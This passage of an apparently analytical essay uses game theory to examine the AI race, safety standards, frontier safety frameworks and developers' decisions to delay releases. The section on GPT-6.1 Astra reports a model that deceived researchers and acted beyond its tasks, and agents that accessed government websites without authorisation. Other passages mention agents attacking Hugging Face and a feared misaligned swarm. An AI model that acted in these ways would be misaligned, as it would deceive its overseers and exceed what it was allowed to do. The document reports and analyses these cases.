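Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that develop AI over many rounds and earn something in each round. With a loss of 10 from the danger and a 90% chance that each round passes without AGI, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if normal development earns a country at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. When AGI seems far off, steady profits can therefore deter countries from racing even if the danger alone would not.

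### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a very different conclusion, which is that a larger disaster does nothing to slow the race. A player can pay a cost I to deploy AGI first. With probability q the system is safe and worth V to the player that deployed it, and nothing to the other. Otherwise both players lose D. The leader and the follower then expect

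leader: qV − (1−q)D − I

follower: −(1−q)D.

The leader's payoff exceeds the follower's by qV − I. Both suffer the same harm from a disaster, so it cancels out of the difference, and each player would rather lead than follow however bad the disaster is.

If V is 100, q is 80%, I is 10 and D is 500, leading is worth −30 and following is worth −100, so each player hurries to deploy a system even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these values of q, I and D, the region runs from 12.5 to 137.5, and doubling D raises the upper limit to 262.5. Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account, because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its rival doesn't strike either, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait.

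But Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than −30. If we add that outcome and assume that each player is first half the time when both rush, the payoffs are 0 for R, −30 for T, −100 for S and −65 for P. This is an assurance game, and waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the rival waits is at least 54%. If D is 1,000 instead of 500, the required chance falls to 21%. In this version of the game, a worse disaster makes restraint easier, as it does in the RAND model.

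Tan explains the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues in much the same way. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before a race begins, while Tan's players are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate. All three models imply that a player gains nothing by holding back if it is level with a rival that is certain to race. They differ on whether the rival's behaviour depends on the player's own.

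Shared danger probably does make restraint worthwhile, at least to some extent. In the Chicago model of competing firms, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to the University of Chicago. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. They lower the payoff when both race to 1, on the grounds that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, on the grounds that winning is worth less. Racing is then no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so a country should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the ranking of the payoffs to count, however,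 and a ranking can't show how much trust a country needs. They take no position on what to do about a rival that will race no matter what, a case they call unrealistic.

Danger also doesn't slow a race if stopping wouldn't remove it. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, a risk remains after both firms have stopped, at a level set by the most advanced technology they reached. A firm then weighs the profit from continuing against only the added danger. If the background danger is already high, the firm has little future profit left to protect and races for longer, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. To predict restraint, one therefore has to know how much of the risk from AI would go away if developers slowed down, as well as how large the risk is.

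### Disagreement about the danger

Two developers with the same products, costs and customers can still play different games, because each acts on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose one of the firms in the first table thinks the hazard is 3% a year and the other thinks it is 9%. The first sees a Deadlock and the second sees an assurance game. Both race anyway because, as Askell and colleagues point out, a confident developer can draw a cautious one into rushing.

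The same thing can happen when the firms agree without knowing it. If both put the risk at 9%, but each thinks the other puts it at 3%, both race. Evidence about the danger is therefore more useful if each developer can see that the others accept it. Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that all countries see the risk the same way, and they list this as a limitation. This limitation matters because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even people who are trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. It also warns that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

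In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what makes coordination so difficult, given that four of the people who seem unable to resist the race also say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Part of the answer may be that a large total risk can be a small hazard in any one year. A 20% chance of disaster spread evenly over five years is a hazard of about 4.5% a year, which is below the 6% cutoff. A chief executive who sincerely believed in that risk could still prefer a race to a joint slowdown if they considered only profits, but might not if they also considered their own survival.

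Players can also disagree about who is more careful. Tan shows that a player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to D times the difference between the two chances of success. In the example with D at 500, a player who considers its system 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70% gains another 50 by leading, on top of the original 70. Here a larger disaster does speed up the race, because it makes it seem more urgent to keep the technology from the rival. Both players may reason like this, though at most one can be right about being safer. Tan's example is Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a correction to what he saw as the misaligned AI of OpenAI and Google.

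### Whose losses count

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster, so they are very tolerant of danger. At a hazard of just under 6% a year, or about a 45% chance of disaster within ten years, they would still rather race together than pace together. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

The gap is clearest at 3%, where both developers are content to race. If each now earns $10 billion a year, racing rather than pacing is worth about $29 billion to them combined. It also imposes an expected cost on outsiders equal to 13% of what a disaster would cost them, even after discounting future harm at the developers' own rate of 20% a year. Racing would therefore be a net loss for society if a disaster cost outsiders more than about $220 billion, unless customers gained enough from having better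 AI sooner.

Tan's version of the best outcome for society similarly leaves out everyone except the two players. It counts the disaster twice, once for each player, so it requires a prize of at least 262.5 before anyone deploys, compared with 137.5 for a player that counts only its own loss. If other people would lose too, the right threshold is higher still.

Developers that cooperate may not choose the safest arrangement either. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the firms are patient enough, the middle region has equilibria in which they take turns developing past the safety threshold. Both firms earn more this way than by pacing, but the public faces a danger that pacing would avoid.

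## Agreeing on standards

Developers that want to coordinate their pace have to agree on what counts as dangerous and how to measure it. They need a standard, which is a published rule about how to build, test or describe a product. Safety standards are much harder to maintain than compatibility standards, because a developer can save time or money by quietly ignoring them. If a developer abandons a compatibility standard, its products stop working with everyone else's.

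### Two formats, one winner

Suppose developers A and B have each designed a format for connecting AI models to outside tools and built their products around it. Tools written for one format don't work with the other. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's format | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |

Once both developers use A's format, B may wish its own had won, but neither has a reason to switch. Switching alone would cut A's payoff from 5 to 1 and B's from 3 to 1. The same holds if both use B's format, so nobody has to inspect or punish anyone. The developers disagree only about which format to use, and each gets 2 more if its own is chosen.

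The dispute can do more harm than that. If A thinks B will give in with probability b, A gets 1 + 4b on average by insisting and 3 − 2b by giving in, so A should insist if b is above a third. In one equilibrium, each developer insists two thirds of the time. They then choose different standards in five cases out of nine, and each gets 2.33 on average, less than the 3 it would get if both used the other developer's preferred standard. If they tossed a coin to choose the standard, each would get 4 on average.

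Timing can decide which format becomes the standard. If toolmakers adopt A's format before B has published one, B's realistic choice is between payoffs of 3 and 1. A poor format can also win this way, and the payoffs then make it hard to replace. Even if the format made customers' files easy to steal, a company that abandoned it on its own would lose access to the tools that support it.

### How the Model Context Protocol spread

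Without a common format, connecting ten AI applications to a hundred tools could take a thousand connectors, one for each pair, but a common format reduces that to 110, one for each application and each tool. This reduction was the main attraction of the Model Context Protocol when Anthropic released it in November 2024. Its first users included Block and several makers of programming tools.

Anthropic's larger rivals followed in the spring of 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for the protocol in March, and Google did so in April. OpenAI's Sam Altman explained that people loved it, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called it a good protocol that was rapidly becoming an open standard. Both men pointed to how many people were already using it, as one would expect in a coordination game. The rivals also had little to give up. Google published its own protocol that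 April, but it connected AI agents to one another, and Google presented it as a complement to Anthropic's.

A company that builds on a competitor's format risks the competitor later changing it to suit itself. Suppose company B is deciding whether to adopt company A's format. B gets 3 if it adopts the format and A leaves it alone, −1 if it adopts the format and A changes it, and 1 if there is no common format. If B expects A to change the format with probability q, adopting it is worth 3 − 4q on average, so B adopts only if q is at most a half. A can lower q by giving away ownership of the format.

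In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, and its first members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Bloomberg and Cloudflare, according to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards*. The move probably reassured companies that were deciding how much to invest in the protocol. It can't explain why the big rivals adopted it, since they had done so months earlier.

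### Why a safety standard needs checking

In the prisoner's dilemma about testing, a developer's payoff is 2 higher if it rushes, whatever its rival does. Signing a standard that requires thorough testing doesn't change that.

Suppose an auditor has probability d of catching a developer that cheats, and a developer that is caught pays a penalty of F. Testing is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if d × F exceeds 2. No penalty is large enough if nobody checks. If the auditor catches one cheat in five, the penalty must exceed 10, which is everything a developer earns when both test.

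Some standards involve both convergent and divergent interests. Developers all gain from using the same form to report accidents, because they can then compare reports. But a common form does not ensure that a developer will report an embarrassing accident.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that a developer can improve its rivals' behaviour by setting an example, a process he calls a "race to the top". In his account, when a developer adopts a good safety practice, customers and staff start to expect the same elsewhere, and rivals copy the practice so as not to look worse.

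Buyers can push competing developers to publish safety policies if the business they would move is worth more than a policy costs. Suppose a policy costs a developer 2, and buyers who insist on one would move business worth 3 from a developer without a policy to a developer with one. The first developer to publish gains 1. Its rival loses 3, or only 2 if it publishes as well. Each developer therefore does better by publishing, whatever the other does, but if both publish, each is 2 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the developers, but the public may gain from it, as customers do from a price war.

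The developers also have a shared reason to weaken their policies. If buyers can't tell a strict policy from a vague one that costs 0.5, both developers can switch to the vague one, keep their customers and save 1.5 each. We should therefore expect rivals to copy the parts of a safety practice that outsiders can see more faithfully than the expensive parts.

#### What rivals copied

Frontier safety frameworks are a good test of the argument. In these documents, a company describes how it will decide that a model has become dangerous and what it will do then. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes their shared approach, in which the company has to carry out particular risk assessments and add safeguards when a system reaches a high-risk capability threshold.

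Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and the South Korean company Naver. The later frameworks also copied the main components, which METR lists as tests for severe risks, protection against theft, safeguards on deployed models and ways of holding the company to account.

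This is evidence that a practice can spread from one company to its rivals in under two years without a law. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the spread, because governments were asking for the same thing. Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and developers made their Seoul promises to governments. The early frameworks probably mattered most because they gave officials something they could ask other developers to match.

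#### What they weakened

A promise to pause development is the most expensive part of a safety framework for a company to keep. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrolled superintelligence, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several of the reviewers are known for their worries about advanced AI, which may have influenced the grades they gave the companies. Those worries are less likely to have affected this finding, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

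Copying can also lower standards. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a conditional promise is reasonable in an assurance game, where a developer benefits from being careful only if others are careful too. But it also means one careless release can lead a second company to loosen its rules, which may then lead a third to do the same.

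The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading companies published fuller versions of their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also says that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. This is roughly what one would expect when outsiders can check more easily that a framework exists than whether it constrains anyone.

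#### What made copying worthwhile

Buyers have helped developers agree on standards, but mostly for the risks that affect buyers themselves. Cohere (2025), a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, wrote in its framework that its customers must satisfy an "ever-growing list of standards and requirements", and that it prioritizes the risks that matter most to them. A bank, for example, is likely to ask whether a model will leak its data, but has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

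Even an interested buyer would struggle to check AI companies' safety claims. These claims still rest on tests that the companies run themselves or on outside testers they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

Governments have given companies a stronger reason to agree on standards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) brought together the lawmakers behind three such laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California applies its law to affect AI governance around the world.

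Making a company's own promises legally binding gives it a reason to keep them vague, unless the law also sets a minimum for what its framework must contain. A developer that promises to pause at a precise threshold can break the law by not pausing, but a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would write one set of safety standards for all the leading developers. The idea comes from Hassabis's July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, and it polices them under government supervision.

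In Hassabis's plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

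The heads of Microsoft, Block and Box endorsed the proposal within a week (Fortune, 2026). Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

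The White House had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but dropped the effort after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, and told the three companies to agree among themselves first. This account comes from unnamed insiders who spoke to the technology news site The Information, whose report 李 (2026) summarises for a Chinese financial outlet in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with the other two on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The body's name and the details below come from the insiders.

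#### What it would do

李 lists four planned functions. Each of them leaves a developer some way to look compliant without being careful.

| Planned function | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|
| Support outside testing before release | Give the testers too little time, or an older version of the model |
| Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Leave out incidents that nobody else noticed |
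| Spell out how to carry out earlier voluntary promises | Press for the weakest reading of each promise |
| Certify independent auditors | Hire the most lenient auditor on the list |

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. It had listed candidates for the top jobs, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and, for scientific adviser, METR founder Beth Barnes, but had not yet approached all of them.

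Which developers the standards would cover is also unsettled. The authority would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

#### What it could enforce

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan does not set out any enforcement powers. This is the largest difference from FINRA. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that it expels loses its business. A developer that left the new authority could keep selling. In the formula above, auditors might raise d, the chance of catching a cheat, but the penalty F would be little more than embarrassment unless customers, insurers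 or the government required membership.

A standard among three companies also doesn't bind other developers. If the members test for three weeks and a capable outsider tests for three days, the members face the same dilemma with the outsider that they had with each other. Hassabis's second stage would have solved this by making the review a condition of selling in the United States, which a purely private body can't do.

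#### How it fits with existing bodies

Two of the authority's jobs overlap with those of the Frontier Model Forum. The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the non-profit in July 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists its tasks as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. These tasks mostly produce knowledge that every member can use. The new authority would go further by taking part in evaluations and deciding who is fit to audit. A person who had worked with the forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public worry.

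The American government already tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to submit new models to it, adding to earlier arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BANG Premier's *Google, Microsoft and xAI Agree to US AI safety testing*. Some members of the working group think the center has too few resources for the job and want the authority to add tests of its own. They had not settled how to divide the work.

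Congress could change the division altogether. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two would leave the testing to independent organisations, a role the authority's certified auditors might fill. None has become law.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were aiming for a launch by the end of the year or in early 2027. As of early December 2026, they had apparently announced neither a launch nor a list of members. Developers may need auditors before the authority can certify any, since six developers have promised the White House that they will each hire one by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

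### Standards as barriers to entry

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the largest American developers in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He did not object to rules as such. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that the dispute was over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. (Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that antitrust law may also deter useful cooperation on safety.)

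The simplest argument that standards favor large developers is that compliance has fixed costs. A review that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Large developers also have more staff to send to the meetings where people write the rules, and the rules may end up matching what those developers already do.

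Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run the model and change it. A company that keeps its weights private can fix a fault after release or cut off a dangerous user, but nobody can recall a published copy. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would work with the standards body on serious weaknesses found after release, and an open-weight developer could do much less about them. This may be a good reason to test open models more strictly before release, though competitors may also find it a convenient argument for a rule that benefits them.

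In his essay, Hassabis replies that any model below the frontier would be exempt, including those from startups and universities. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and frontier models would face the same review whether open or closed. Industry would provide most of the money. If the first round does leave out most open developers, the founders will initially bear nearly all of the cost.

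That answers the point about fixed costs fairly well for small developers with modest models, but less well for a small company that builds a very capable one. An exemption can also hurt the company that receives it. The government's voluntary review, agreed with large developers in August 2026, appears to leave out open-weight models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a worry that customers will therefore prefer closed models that count as "government-approved". Hassabis himself expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, and if the label attracts customers to the companies that hold it, other developers will lose some of theirs.

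Exemptions also weaken safety. Nolan points out that the models that most worry Washington include open ones from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are close to the American frontier. A threshold based on capability would cover these models, but one based on company size or closed weights would not.

The founders are also not simply opposed to open models. OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter supporting them, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei agreed with the letter's claim that open models widen access and strengthen competition.

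### Whom a standard serves

Incumbents can profit from a standard that makes nobody safer. Suppose compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. A small developer that earns a profit of $8 million closes, and each of three large ones gains $15 million from its former customers and from higher prices. After paying for compliance, each large developer is $5 million better off. If customers lose $20 million, the total for everyone is

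3 × 5 − 8 − 20 = −13.

The standard is good for society only if it prevents more than $13 million of expected harm a year. We can't tell whether it does from the founders' support, since they would support it either way, or from the closure of a small competitor, since a standard that prevents $50 million of harm could have the same effect.

A more informative test is whether the standard changes what its founders do. If all three could comply from the first day without delaying a model or hiring a tester, the standard can only constrain other companies. One could apply the draft rules to the founders' last few releases and count how many would have failed. If the rules would have delayed even one of those releases, it is harder to explain the standard as an attempt to hinder competitors.

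A standard's scope can also show whose interests it serves. Incumbents gain most from rules about products, since these apply to any rival that wants to sell. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A standard written for the public would therefore cover what developers do with unreleased models, although this restricts the companies with the most advanced ones.

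The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares developers that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate them before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that developers fund shared testing equipment, and that no industry money pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". It also recommends guaranteeing evaluators access to models. At present, each developer decides what access to give for each release, under a confidentiality agreement.

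Board seats for public members are a weaker safeguard. FINRA's public governors outnumber those from industry, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes a concern that public members' interests can shift over time. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, or may want to. Paying for standards without developers' money is easier than finding experts with no stake, because writing a definition costs little compared with the computing power needed to run the tests.

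Once a standard is in use, small developers' experience would be a further check on it. If a company with a safe model can afford to pass, and can find out why if it fails, the standard is at least measuring safety. But if the benchmarks are secret and equally safe models pass or fail depending on the developer's size, Gomez's complaint is probably right.

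## Deciding when to release or delay a model

Standards can list the tests a model should pass, but the developer usually still decides when to release it. Releasing sooner brings in revenue earlier and may win customers who stay for years. Delaying gives the developer time to find faults that would hurt its users or other people, but it also gives rivals time to launch first.

The reasons to release a model quickly are mostly financial. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to keep improving their models to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years, and developers have to earn a profit on it. Customers may also leave for open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. But companies also have a reason to delay, because Mills notes that they may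 face civil or criminal liability if their products are unsafe.

### The value of a month

Suppose a developer is considering a month's delay. Let f be the amount by which another month of testing lowers the chance of a serious failure, and L what that failure would cost the developer. Waiting costs it m in profit. It also loses customers worth k for good if a rival launches during the month, which has probability q. The developer gains by waiting if

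fL > m + qk.

If testing cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 2% and a failure would cost the developer $3 billion, testing reduces the expected loss by $90 million. If the delay would cost $60 million, plus another $90 million if a rival launches in the meantime, the developer should wait only if it thinks the chance of a rival launching is less than a third.

The calculation for society also counts gains and losses to everyone else. If a failure would also cost other people $5 billion, the extra month averts $240 million of expected harm. The developer loses $60 million in profit, and customers lose perhaps $80 million by getting the model later. When customers switch to a rival, one company's loss is another's gain, so switching doesn't change the total. Waiting is then best for society whether or not a rival launches, provided the rival's model is no more dangerous. The same developer's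 interests can therefore match society's when no competitor is about to launch and conflict with them when one is.

The profit m is only what the new model would earn beyond what the old one earns. A developer with a popular recent model therefore loses less profit by delaying the next one.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet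 the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

Self-interest explains much of this. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so m was probably small. It also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not have to wait long for the next improvement. L was probably large because the faults would have hurt paying customers, who do not want an agent working in their files to lie about what it did there.

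A failure at that time would also have been more damaging than usual. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and another incident so soon afterwards would have been very hard to explain. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

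But the delay had a commercial cost, because customers pay for models that can work without human help, and Gangwar writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better at this than its predecessor. OpenAI may well have acted partly out of concern for outsiders, but this case can't show how much, because the same faults also threatened customers. A better test of that concern would be a delay over a danger that customers never see, such as help with biological weapons, at a time when a rival was about to launch.

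### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can also decide in advance when it will hold back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements after a rival's careless release, but only if it confirms that the release has happened, publicly acknowledges the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

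OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. This is a fair argument about misuse, because refusing to help a criminal with a cyberattack prevents few attacks if a rival's model gives the same help. It is a poor argument about loss of control, because each additional system without adequate safeguards adds its own risk, even if a rival's agents are already out of control.

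The conditions also leave OpenAI considerable discretion. If its safeguards scored 10 on some scale and a careless rival's scored 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still meet the requirement to be more protective than its rival. The condition on overall risk should prevent a drop that large, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever other developers did. In February 2026, version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone. According to TIME's *Anthropic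 Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Kaplan's claim is too strong if each developer's own systems are dangerous. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint made a catastrophe less likely, though that lab lost a lot by holding back. But the labs in this model don't influence one another's safety practices, and that influence is a large part of what Anthropic says it would lose.

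Making a delay conditional on being ahead also has some logic, since a leader can slow down without losing first place. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, and in a close race the condition isn't met. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken the new promise, because the company judges for itself whether it is leading and whether the risk is significant.

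In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The organisers cited the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). That change took away a protection outsiders thought they had. The best reply on Anthropic's behalf is that a pledge it would not have kept under pressure was worth little, and that it was better to say so before the pressure came, but this defends only the company's honesty.

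### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Employees had argued for slowing down before the chief executives did. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

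That September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. He also thought that slowing down had become more useful, since researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weaker models of 2023, while current models show many of the problems they need to study.

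Amodei proposed three steps, each needing more cooperation than the last:

1. Developers give outside evaluators ongoing access to their systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

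The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that development should slow, but Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that this would be enough. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he says the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

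Others distrusted the proposal because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI riskier but points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked all developers to slow down. If they all slow down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. Anthropic's interest in such a deal doesn't make it bad for the public, but Anthropic gave up little by proposing it. A delay that only Anthropic observed would be better evidence that it is willing to put safety ahead of its commercial interests.

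#### What Anthropic then did alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for it. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay was at least six weeks, and Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay.

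News reports sometimes confused this with Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models, which it had imposed because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's account of that pause and of an earlier limit on the use of one model inside the company. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

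Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks would set Anthropic back as much as losing three months would have the year before.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although AI stocks had fallen in September after the first calls for a slowdown. But one day's trading is weak evidence that safety is profitable. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread the weekend before, though the company had not confirmed them. Some buyers may have believed the rumours, or thought that six weeks would make little difference to profits.

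### What one developer's restraint can achieve

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will make little difference to the danger, either. In their model, postponing the pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they believe is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving training methods with their existing models, so the run that starts in January may be better than one started in November would have been.

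A wait before using each new model for research delays AI progress more, because it slows the process by which AI speeds up AI development. Amodei proposed that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Dewi Gould and J Bostock, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) presents a similar calculation using the AI Futures Project's model. The table gives the estimated delay to three milestones.

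| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The waiting period delays superintelligence by more than its own length because it recurs with each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so they support each other less than they seem to. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain, and assumes that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

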